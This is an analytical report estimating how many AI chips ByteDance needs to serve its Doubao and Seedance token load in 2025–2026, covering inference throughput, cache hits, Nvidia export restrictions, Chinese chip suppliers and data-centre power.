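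The ten-second clip uses about 206,000 tokens and costs 9.5 yuan. The 50-step agent task uses 13 times as many tokens but costs less than half as much. Prices include profit, so they measure computing only roughly. Still, Volcano Engine charges 38 times as much for a token of generated video as for a token of cached text, and profit margins alone are unlikely to explain that gap.

The computing needed per video token can also vary. Seedance is based on diffusion, in which a model starts with random noise and refines the whole clip over a series of passes. The billing formula does not include the number of passes, so a clip made in 32 passes has as many tokens as one made in four by the same model, but needs roughly eight times as much computing. Both numbers are realistic, since 黄 and 樊 use 32 as an example for one of Seedance's competitors and report that developers had cut another model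 to four.

Seedance 2.0 mini, which ByteDance released in June 2026, costs 23 yuan per million tokens, half the price of the full model, according to 硅星人's *剪映和即梦，争抢Seedance* (2026). The price per second of video is about half as well, so a clip uses about the same number of tokens with either model. The mini version is also faster, which suggests that each token takes less computing.

Video and text generation suit different chips. A language model fetches its weights from memory for every token it writes, so its speed depends heavily on memory speed. A diffusion model works on the whole clip in each pass and does much more arithmetic per fetch. Tan told 界面新闻 that Seedance can therefore run on low-end chips and does not compete with coding and agent models for computing power.

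吕 (2026) reports in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* that some models also use up a Doubao Work user's quota faster than others. If the daily token count triples, the computing needed could rise by much more or much less than that, depending on which tokens ByteDance adds.

### Queues and restricted sales in 2026

Demand for Seedance 2.0 exceeded capacity almost immediately. On 11 February 2026, Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 may open its API as early as after the holiday* (2026) reported that companies might get API access from 24 February, but that a stable supply of computing power could be a problem. Some users waited hours for a short clip that month. Volcano Engine published API prices in early March but limited access to ByteDance's own products and invited companies, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). TechNode reported that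 a public test for companies had begun by early April.

Copyright protection and face checks, as well as a shortage of chips, may have contributed to the delay. Disney had accused ByteDance in February of training the model on its works without permission, and Tan said the company spent several months on these safeguards before opening the API.

The sales terms are also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. 黄 and 樊 report that Volcano Engine sold Seedance 2.0 through annual contracts that set how many clips a customer could generate at once, and that even customers who committed tens of millions of yuan usually got no more than about 10% back in computing vouchers. These terms look like rationing, but 黄 and 樊 also describe them as part of a sales method in which Volcano Engine showed off the model, then opened access in stages while demand built up. The February queues are stronger evidence of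 a shortage because those users already had access and still couldn't get their clips.

By summer, the evidence of a chip shortage was mixed. Tan said in June that allocating computing power was "not a problem at all". Yet ByteDance had been discussing the purchase of at least 50,000 chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, mainly for inference, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026). DoNews' *火山引擎推Agent/Coding Plan限时2.5折优惠* (2026) reports that from 8 June to 27 August, Volcano Engine took 75% off the first two months of its coding and agent subscriptions. ByteDance would have had little reason to offer this discount if it had been badly short of chips for agents.

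Video buyers also gained bargaining power. They had almost none in the first half of the year, but by September Seedance prices were falling, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. Seedance 2.5 had launched at a price about 50% higher than its predecessor's, just as short-drama producers were struggling with an oversupply of shows. 黄 and 樊 found that customers who had asked how to get Seedance 2.0 were now asking how to use less of Seedance 2.5.

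Little of this was visible in 2025. ByteDance already had video models, but people used them more at weekends than on working days, and Tan said this reversed only after Seedance 2.0 came out. Agents were also at an early stage. Tan recalled that the industry was still discussing whether 2025 was the first year of agents, and KrASIA reports that Doubao's coding ability made no major breakthrough before version 2.1, in June 2026.

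The Doubao models had reached 50 trillion tokens a day before video and agents came into wide commercial use. The first known reports of queues and restricted sales date from February 2026, seven weeks after news of the 160 billion yuan budget. The surge in demand may help explain why ByteDance raised the budget in May, but it can explain the original plan only if the company expected it.

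## Estimating how many chips the token load needs

The number of tokens an AI chip can process depends on how many calculations it can do per second and how quickly it can read data from its memory. Calculation speed is usually the bottleneck when the model processes input tokens (prefill), and memory speed is usually the bottleneck when it generates output tokens (decode). An output token therefore takes more chip time than an input token, and a chip that does well at one stage may do poorly at the other.

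### Why input and output tokens differ in cost

In prefill, the chip can read a weight once and use it for thousands of input tokens. In decode, it has to read the weights again for every new token, along with its saved work on the conversation so far, the key-value (KV) cache. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) gives the amount of data for one pass of decode, which adds one token to every answer in progress:

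bytes read = 2 × N + κ × total context tokens

N is the number of parameters, each taking two bytes. κ is the size of the KV cache per token, and the context tokens are all the tokens in the conversations the chip is processing. Dividing the bytes read by the memory speed gives the time for one pass.

Suppose a model has 20 billion parameters, and each conversation has 5,000 tokens of context at 100 kilobytes per token. The weights take up 40 GB and each conversation's cache 0.5 GB. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, reads 4,000 GB a second from memory. With one user, it reads 40.5 GB per pass and generates 99 tokens a second. With 20 users, it reads 50 GB per pass and generates 1,600 tokens a second in total. Each user's answer appears about a fifth more slowly, but the chip generates 16 times as many tokens.

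This is why companies process requests in batches. Longer conversations reduce the benefit of batching because each user has a separate cache. If the 20 conversations were four times as long, the caches would take up 40 GB and total output would fall to 1,000 tokens a second. Model developers have therefore worked hard to shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its design needs about 2% as much cache as a common older design when the context is a million tokens long.

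With a large enough batch, calculation becomes the bottleneck in decode too. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team, gives the minimum batch that fully uses a chip as its operations per second divided by the bytes it can read per second. Nvidia's older A100 needs 156 requests at once. By the same rule, the H20 needs only 37, while the H800, another Nvidia chip for China, needs 295. The H800 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20 but reads memory about 16% more slowly, according to the specifications in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The H20 is therefore much weaker at prefill, but the gap in decode is smaller.

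Large batches also make each user wait longer. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, Zhang and colleagues run 48 requests per chip in the slowest service tier and 12 in the fastest. Each chip generates 714 tokens a second in the slowest tier and 423 in the fastest, so offering the fastest service takes nearly 70% more chips for decode. In a more extreme example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total throughput from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

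### Cache hits and active parameters

*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of Alibaba Cloud's AI services, explains that a cache hit is possible when two requests begin with the same text. A hit saves most of the prefill work on that text but not the decode work, which still requires reading the saved data for every new token.

How often this happens depends heavily on the type of work. *SwiftCache* (2026) gives hit rates of 90.7% for conversations with several turns, 6.3% for summaries and 0.1% for code completion. Rates can also differ between similar workloads. *DualMap* (2026) reports a rate of only about 40% for a set of real chatbot requests. In *h1* (2026), which tests AI agents on mathematical proofs, the share of input read from cache ranges from 55% to 97% depending on the model and the test.

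Models with fewer active parameters need fewer calculations per token. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it divides many of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

The saving is smaller in practice than these numbers suggest, because the whole model still has to fit in memory and the experts split the batch between them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. With 156 requests, each expert gets only 39 on average, so an A100 can use at most a quarter of its computing power on them. R1 uses eight of 256 experts in each layer, so by the same reasoning it needs a batch 32 times as large as a model without experts would. DeepSeek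 gets such batches by spreading one copy of the model over 144 chips for decode and pooling the requests.

### An estimate from DeepSeek's servers

The number of chips a company needs for inference is:

chips = daily tokens × peak factor ÷ tokens one chip serves per day

The peak factor is the load at the busiest time divided by the average load. The best public evidence for tokens per chip is DeepSeek's disclosure about its servers for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the disclosure, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens in that period, including 342 billion cache hits, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips.

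techpartner.news' *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports that DeepSeek's daily cost is $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, which confirms the figure of 1,814 chips.

Each chip therefore served about 428 million tokens a day. At that rate, the Doubao models' 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025 would need about 117,000 H800s, and the 180 trillion in June 2026 would need about 420,000. These figures are based on an average hour and exclude spare chips. They also assume that Doubao's models, software and mix of tokens resemble DeepSeek's in early 2025.

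At its busiest, DeepSeek used 278 servers, 23% more than its average. If Doubao's peak were also 23% above its average, it would need about 143,000 chips in December and 516,000 in June. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training when demand fell at night, so the extra chips didn't have to sit idle.

Splitting the load by stage makes the estimate easier to adapt to ByteDance. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's rates as 4,026 new input tokens per second for each prefill chip and 1,850 output tokens per second for each decode chip. At those rates, DeepSeek's daily totals would take about 760 chips for prefill and 1,050 for decode, or 1,810 in total, close to the 1,814 DeepSeek used. Decode would take 58% of the chips, although output was 22% of the tokens.

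ByteDance's services seem to generate less output per input token than DeepSeek's. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them and found that input was 8.5 and 11 times as long as output, so output was about a tenth of all tokens. If the whole load had that share of output, and cache hits were as common as at DeepSeek, 50 trillion tokens would need about 88,000 H800s.

### Newer models and different chips

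Engineers have since published rates for several other chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers the H100, the version of the H800 that Nvidia sold outside China. Zhang and colleagues tested R1 on the H20. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives H20 rates for a newer and larger model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) covers the GB200, a newer generation of Nvidia chip. The table applies DeepSeek's mix of new input, cache hits and output to each set of rates.

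| Chip and model | New input tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Chips for 50 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, V3 and R1, in service (February 2025) | 4,026 | 1,850 | 117,000 |
| H100, DeepSeek, test (May 2025) | 6,538 | 2,788 | 75,000 |
| H20, R1, test (September 2025) | 2,063 | 713 | 272,000 |
| H20, V4-Pro, test (August 2026) | 1,056 | 584 | 402,000 |
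| GB200, V3/R1, test (September 2025) | 26,156 | 13,386 | 17,000 |

The same load could need 17,000 GB200s or 272,000 H20s, so an estimate means little unless it names the chip. Li and colleagues mention the H20 and the L20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, as examples of the hardware on ByteDance's serving platform. If H20s handled most of the load in 2025, it needed well over 117,000 chips.

Chips also tend to run slower in daily service than in tests. At the H100 rates in the table, DeepSeek's load in February 2025 would have needed about 146 servers, but DeepSeek used 227. The H100 test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's output tokens had an average context of nearly 5,000 tokens. A company with live users also needs some spare capacity for sudden changes in demand.

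On the other hand, DeepSeek may be more efficient than most operators. In SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, each H200 processed 1,388 tokens a second when users received 30 tokens a second. The requests had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At DeepSeek's rates, an H800 would process around 3,560 tokens a second with the same mix, even though its memory is slower. Part of the gap is because DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which allows larger batches, but SemiAnalysis's best result at any speed was 2,965 tokens a second per chip.

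The newer V4-Pro shows why active parameters aren't enough to compare models. It uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, about a third more than R1, but needs 48% more H20s in the table. Its 1.6 trillion total parameters take up much more memory, which leaves less room for users' caches. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* gives 370 tokens a second for an H200, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 2,178 for the newer B200, which also served each user faster.

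### An estimate from the number of calculations

The other approach starts from the model's size. For each token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per active parameter, so R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token. The number of chips for an average hour is then:

chips = tokens to compute × 2 × active parameters ÷ (operations per chip per day × utilization)

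Utilization here means the share of a chip's maximum computing power that the system uses. With DeepSeek's mix, 44% of all tokens are cache hits, so about 28 trillion of the 50 trillion need computing. Processing them takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day. An H800 can do up to 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day. At full utilization, about 12,000 H800s would be enough.

No real system comes close to full utilization. At an assumed 30%, the load would need about 40,000 chips in December 2025 and 145,000 in June 2026, roughly a third of the estimates based on DeepSeek's servers. The two methods agree only if utilization is about 10%.

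By the two-operations rule, DeepSeek's rates mean its chips used about 15% of their maximum calculating power in prefill and 7% in decode. The H20s in the test by Zhang and colleagues reached 52% and 18%, because they have much less calculating power to leave unused. Some of the remaining power goes to attention, which the rule doesn't count. In this step the model compares a token with the earlier ones, and it takes longer as conversations grow. Chips also lose time waiting for memory and exchanging data with each other.

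The estimate from DeepSeek's servers is therefore more reliable, because it already includes all these losses. The calculation rule is mainly useful for setting a lower limit and for judging how a change in model size might affect the load.

### How the estimates change with the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time for a load of 50 trillion tokens a day on H800s. The starting case is a model with 37 billion active parameters, where output makes up 22% of tokens and 56% of input tokens are cache hits, with no allowance for peaks and no video. At 180 trillion tokens a day, all the results would be 3.6 times as high.

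| Change | Estimate from DeepSeek's servers | Estimate from calculations, at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 117,000 | 40,000 |
| 13 billion active parameters | 41,000 | 14,000 |
| 49 billion active parameters | 155,000 | 53,000 |
| 10% output | 88,000 | 36,000 |
| No cache hits | 180,000 | 72,000 |
| Cache hits for 90% of the input | 79,000 | 21,000 |
| Half the utilization | 234,000 | 81,000 |
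| Peak factor of 1.23 | 143,000 | 49,000 |
| Peak factor of 1.5 | 175,000 | 61,000 |
| 1% video | 127,000 | 44,000 |
| 10% video | 222,000 | 77,000 |

The rows for model size assume chip time is proportional to active parameters, which probably understates the chip time very large models need. The video rows assume a video token takes ten times as much computing as the average token. This is a guess, although the price of Seedance 2.0 is more than 20 times the average price for coding and agent work. If video was around 1% of the load, as the sales figures suggest, even a large error in this guess would change the total only moderately.

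Agents make a much bigger difference to the estimate for 2026. The roughly 130 trillion daily tokens added between December 2025 and June 2026 would need about 304,000 more H800s if they had DeepSeek's mix of cache hits, new input and output. They would need only about 45,000 if they all had the mix that fits Volcano Engine's prices for coding and agent work, which is 89% cache hits, 10% new input and 1% output.

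That low figure is somewhat optimistic, because agents work with long contexts, which slow decode. On H20s running V4-Pro, LMSYS measured 703 output tokens per second per chip with a context of about 4,000 tokens, but 177 with a million. If all the agents' output were decoded at a quarter of the speed, the additional tokens would need about 70,000 chips. Prefill also slows when the context is very long. Still, growth in agent use could well have required far fewer additional chips than you would expect from the daily token count.

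The two mixes give a range of about 160,000 to 420,000 H800s for June 2026, before any allowance for peaks. ByteDance's requirement could lie outside this range if its models are much smaller or larger than R1, or if most of its chips are slower than H800s.

### What ByteDance's own research achieved

ByteDance has worked on both problems that keep utilization low: experts that get too few tokens and chips that sit idle when demand falls.

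MegaScale-Infer puts the attention part of a model and the experts on separate chips. Several groups of attention chips send tokens to the same experts, so each expert gets a larger batch. To keep both sets of chips busy, the system splits the requests into smaller batches and passes them back and forth, so the experts work on one batch while the attention chips work on another.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on eight servers, each with eight A100-generation Nvidia chips. They ran three mixture-of-experts models with 132 to 317 billion parameters. The requests came from ByteDance's own services and had a median of 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens. They measured only decode and compared the results with those of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two widely used serving programs.

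On the two smaller models, MegaScale-Infer generated up to 2.56 times as many tokens per chip as vLLM and 1.28 times as many as TensorRT-LLM. On the largest model, the ratios were 7.11 and 1.90. The gains were larger partly because vLLM and TensorRT-LLM had to split that model across two servers, which they did inefficiently.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a mixed cluster, in which H20s handled attention and L40S chips, which are cheaper and better at calculation, handled the experts. For the same cost, it produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as TensorRT-LLM did on H20s alone. The paper's introduction puts the gain at 1.7 times per dollar but doesn't explain the difference.

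If the 1.90-fold gain applied to all of Doubao's decode, the 117,000-chip estimate would fall to about 85,000. But the 117,000 figure probably includes much of that gain already, because DeepSeek's servers pool requests to give each expert a larger batch. The test also allowed up to 150 milliseconds per token, or about seven tokens a second. That is a third of the speed DeepSeek's users received, and faster service would require smaller batches.

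*Taming the Chaos* (Li et al.) describes HeteroScale, a system designed to reduce idle chips. It adds servers when demand rises and releases them when it falls, while keeping the ratio of prefill to decode units fixed. The best ratio ranged from 1:5 to 9:1, depending on the service. If the ratio is wrong, one group of chips sits idle waiting for the other.

HeteroScale sets the number of servers based on output tokens per second. Li and colleagues found that chip utilization, the more obvious measure, doesn't work for decode because it is high even when the load is light.

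In one chat service that runs a version of Doubao 1.6, HeteroScale cut chip use by 41.3%. Prefill chips were busy 76.2% of the time, up from 46.8%, and decode chips 82.2%, down from 86.0%. The paper's headline result is that utilization was 26.6 percentage points higher in services with HeteroScale than in those without it, but the two groups of services may have differed in other ways. Overall utilization rose by only 8.6 points between a date before the wide rollout and a recent one.

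The system saves hundreds of thousands of chip-hours a day, and every 100,000 of them equals about 4,200 chips running around the clock. The saving comes from using the same chips for other work at night. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips ByteDance has to buy, because it still needs enough for the busiest hour. DeepSeek also used its chips for other work at night, so the saving shouldn't be subtracted from the estimate based on DeepSeek's servers.

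As a rough check, *Taming the Chaos* reports that in 2025 HeteroScale managed tens of thousands of ByteDance's own chips, which together processed trillions of input tokens and hundreds of billions of output tokens a day. If this means 2 to 10 trillion tokens on 20,000 to 90,000 chips, each chip averaged 22 million to 500 million tokens a day. DeepSeek's 428 million is near the top of that range, so ByteDance's chips probably processed fewer tokens each, which means 50 trillion tokens a day would have needed more than 117,000 of them.

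### Errors that distort the estimates

Confusing a chip with a server makes the result wrong by a factor of eight. The English version of DeepSeek's disclosure gives 73,700 input tokens a second for "each H800", but this is the rate for a server with eight H800s. Treating it as the rate for one chip cuts the estimate for 50 trillion tokens from 117,000 chips to about 15,000. The mistake is easy to spot, because if each chip ran at that rate, DeepSeek would have needed only 227 chips for its whole load.

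Rates that include cache hits can cause an even larger error. SemiAnalysis measured about 55,500 tokens per second per chip for V4-Pro on GB200s with coding agents. On the similar B200, with single requests and the same speed per user, the rate was 2,742. Most of the agents' input came from the cache. SemiAnalysis warns in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* that the two tests measure different things. For a model this large, a rate of tens of thousands of tokens per second per chip almost always means the test counted cache hits or measured only prefill.

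The Doubao count has the same problem, since it may or may not include cache hits. If it excludes them, all 50 trillion tokens need computing, and the estimate based on DeepSeek's servers rises from 117,000 to about 209,000 chips.

The word "utilization" can also mislead. Li and colleagues report that decode chips were 82.2% utilized, meaning the share of time the chips were busy. The formula needs the share of maximum calculating power used, which was about 7% in DeepSeek's decode. Someone who put 80% into the formula would conclude that 15,000 H800s could handle the December load. When an estimate is several times below what real operators use for a similar load, this mistake is often the cause.

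An estimate can also count the peak twice by mistake. DeepSeek's figure of 428 million tokens per chip is based on its average number of servers, so it needs a peak factor. Dividing its daily tokens by the number of chips in the 278 servers it used at the busiest time gives 349 million per chip, which already allows for the peak. Applying the peak factor of 1.23 to that figure as well would wrongly raise the December estimate from about 143,000 chips to about 176,000.

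Early tests of a new model can be misleading because engineers haven't yet adapted their software to it. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement within 26 days of V4's release. LMSYS raised V4-Pro's output per H20 chip 2.2-fold at the same batch size through better software alone. A company that bought chips based on the first results would have bought far too many.

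## The chips and data centres ByteDance could obtain

The Doubao load may have needed about 117,000 H800s in December 2025 and up to 420,000 in June 2026, but ByteDance couldn't simply order that many chips. Since 2022, the US government has restricted which Nvidia chips can be exported to China, and the Chinese government now also restricts which ones can be imported. Chinese suppliers make fewer AI chips than Chinese companies want to buy.

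### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia kept the H20's computing power below the limit in the US rules but gave the chip fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies rushed to order at least $16 billion of Nvidia chips, probably mostly H20s, as Qianer Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

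In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia's chips disappeared from the Chinese market for a while, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Washington agreed that summer to grant licences, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them. ByteDance's existing H20s kept working, so part of the load in 2025 ran on chips paid for from earlier budgets.

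The H200 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20 and reads memory about 20% faster. When Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, ByteDance and Alibaba quickly contacted Nvidia about buying the chip, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA’s H200 wins approval but its entry into China remains uncertain* (2025). In the same weeks, ByteDance planned a test order of 20,000, which was large for a test but small relative to its budget. At the rate DeepSeek achieved on H800s, 20,000 chips could process about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, or a sixth of the Doubao load that month.

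Beijing's position was unclear. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*, citing Reuters, reports that Beijing approved the purchase of about 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together in January 2026. But in May, Feng wrote that Chinese companies still could not import the chip. Both reports could be true if the January decision was only approval in principle, because each purchase also needed permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes this requirement as a blockade.

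In mid-July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Within weeks, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the first sizeable deliveries, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

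By November, around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Keeping them there solved Beijing's problem but not ByteDance's, because the city lacks the electricity to run so many chips. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

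Those sales are too small to account for the chips in Hong Kong. At $20,000 each, the price in the test order, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 H200s. At the $30,000 to $40,000 that HotHardware gives, it would buy only 60,000 to 80,000. Kessler's testimony rules out large deliveries before July, so Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of the 600,000. We therefore shouldn't count those chips toward any Chinese company's spending.

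ByteDance's 10,000 H200s would have cost $200 million to $400 million, roughly 2% to 3% of its 2026 processor budget. At DeepSeek's H800 rate, they could process about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or 2% of the load in June. ByteDance may have received more in the autumn, but in November Reuters still put the number at about 10,000 per company. So nearly all of the growth in Doubao usage in 2026 must have run on other chips.

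### Chinese suppliers

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. It shipped 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. SMIC, which manufactures the chips, has poor yields, so many of the chips on each silicon wafer don't work. The problem is worst for large chips because a single defect ruins more silicon. SMIC therefore had good commercial reasons to use most of its capacity for small phone processors instead.

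Each 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Huawei makes up for this by connecting 384 of them in one system, which performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. That works out at 781 trillion per chip, nearly 80% of an H800's rate. Huawei's paper on the system reports 1,943 output tokens a second for each 910C running a DeepSeek model, compared with the 1,850 DeepSeek got from an H800. Huawei was testing its own hardware, so its figure is probably somewhat too high.

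In computing power alone, the 420,000 H800s estimated for June 2026 are equivalent to about 530,000 Huawei 910Cs, or four-fifths of the number Huawei produced in 2025. ByteDance had to compete for those chips with every other large Chinese company, so it could hardly have relied on Huawei alone.

Cambricon is the other large Chinese supplier, and ByteDance also considered smaller ones. Howard Liu (2026) says Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and Enflame were trying to win its orders. By June 2026, ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar "at a favourable price", according to two of Liu's sources, and was talking to several other chipmakers. A 2026 ServerNews headline also names Baidu, an internet company that designs its own AI chips, as a potential supplier.

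Political pressure partly explains these purchases. Feng writes that Chinese technology companies now commonly set aside more money for domestic chips, to reduce their exposure to US decisions and because Beijing has asked them to. A company that buys Chinese chips for these reasons may get less computing power per yuan than from Nvidia's. It may also have to buy them before its workload requires them, because ordering now helps secure a place in next year's production.

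### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance is designing a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in every server. CPUs work alongside AI chips, preparing requests, passing them on and running the software around the model. Agents add to this work because CPUs also carry out their actions, such as opening a file or running a test.

ByteDance has used an early version of its CPU internally since late 2025. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to finish designing the next version by early 2027 and to mass-produce it in the second half of that year. ByteDance is working with the US chip company Qualcomm to speed up development and help secure manufacturing capacity. Chen links the project to rising computing demand from Doubao and Seedance, but doesn't attribute this explanation to any source. A chip that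 reaches mass production in late 2027 can't have relieved a shortage in 2026, though its development may have accounted for some of that year's spending.

Even less is public about ByteDance's AI processor, because the company has never disclosed its progress in chip design. The best evidence is indirect. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, lists ByteDance with the chip designers Huawei HiSilicon and Hygon among companies competing for packaging materials. A company that only bought finished chips would normally leave its suppliers to obtain those materials. ByteDance may also buy AI chips from Qualcomm, according to a ServerNews headline about the $70 billion spending plan.

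A US rule of November 2026 could delay the chips ByteDance designs itself. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) reports that large manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a narrower restriction that leaves manufacturers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a data-centre AI chip. Under either reading, ByteDance would find it harder to have an advanced AI processor made abroad, and SMIC's capacity in China is already scarce.

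The table brings together what each type of chip is reported to do and how many ByteDance is known to have.

| Chip | Reported use | What ByteDance has |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 and L20 | Inference | Part of its serving platform in 2025, number unknown |
| Nvidia H200 | Training and inference | About 10,000 in mainland China |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Mainly inference | Tens of thousands |
| Huawei and Cambricon | Training and inference | Number unknown |
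| ByteDance CPU | Software around the models | Early version in use |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Training, services outside China | Number unknown |

Inference is easier than training to move to a new supplier's chips. A group of chips can answer requests without exchanging data with other groups, so ByteDance can add a batch of Iluvatar chips for one model without changing the rest of its system. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt them all. ByteDance's engineers have also spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips. If ByteDance reserves its best Nvidia chips for training, growing usage will mostly lead it to buy Chinese chips.

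### What memory and substrates add to the cost

AI servers need a lot of memory, inside the AI chips and beside the CPU. One of Feng's sources cited the rising price of memory as a reason for the May budget increase of at least 40 billion yuan.

No one has said how much of the increase went to memory. If memory made up a fifth of the original budget, or 32 billion yuan, a 50% rise in its price would account for 16 billion of the extra 40 billion, and a 125% rise would account for all of it. The fifth is only an assumption, but higher memory prices could explain a substantial part of the increase without any additional usage.

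The substrate shortage may limit capacity more than it raises prices. A substrate is the small, dense board that sits under a chip and connects it to the rest of the server. A finished chip can't be used without one, so a missing substrate can hold up the whole server even though it costs a small fraction of the chip's price.

Wang writes that ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. This is more than the 85 billion yuan it set aside for complete AI processors in 2026. Either ByteDance expects to buy many times more chips by 2030, or the figure covers much more than substrates. The report is safer to read as a sign that ByteDance is worried about supply than as a forecast of its spending.

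### How much power the chips need

Data centres are usually compared by the electrical power they can supply. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, and its standard server with eight of them at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the CPUs, memory, fans and network parts use the rest. Data centre cooling and power losses add to the server's power use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. According to 7zi's *China Data Center Industry 2025*, China requires new data centres to bring their PUE below 1.25 by 2026.

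power per chip = 10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.25 = 1.6 kW

100,000 chips × 1.6 kW = 160 megawatts

SemiAnalysis puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's one-fifth share is roughly 4.8 gigawatts. The table compares the earlier chip estimates with that figure. The H800 draws as much power as the H200. The H20 draws only 400 watts, but the rest of its server still needs about as much power as the rest of an H200 server.

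| Load | Chips | Power | Share of 4.8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion tokens a day (December 2025) | 117,000 H800s | 190 megawatts | 4% |
| 50 trillion tokens a day (December 2025) | 272,000 H20s | 330 megawatts | 7% |
| 180 trillion tokens a day (June 2026) | 420,000 H800s | 670 megawatts | 14% |
| 180 trillion tokens a day (June 2026) | 980,000 H20s | 1,190 megawatts | 25% |

Even the largest of these estimates leaves three-quarters of ByteDance's capacity for other work. Much of that capacity probably goes to storing and delivering Douyin's videos, recommending them and choosing advertisements. Training and Volcano Engine's conventional cloud customers also use some of it. ByteDance's one-fifth share of national capacity is therefore poor evidence of how much computing the Doubao models need.

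The 4.8 gigawatt figure is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis gathered information on about 1,000 data centres and 60 operators, but ByteDance publishes nothing about its own data centres, according to a ServerNews summary based on the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. Goldman Sachs expected China's data centres to reach 30 gigawatts in 2025, and a fifth of that would be 6 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis and Goldman Sachs may define capacity differently, since some counts include cooling and others only the computing equipment.

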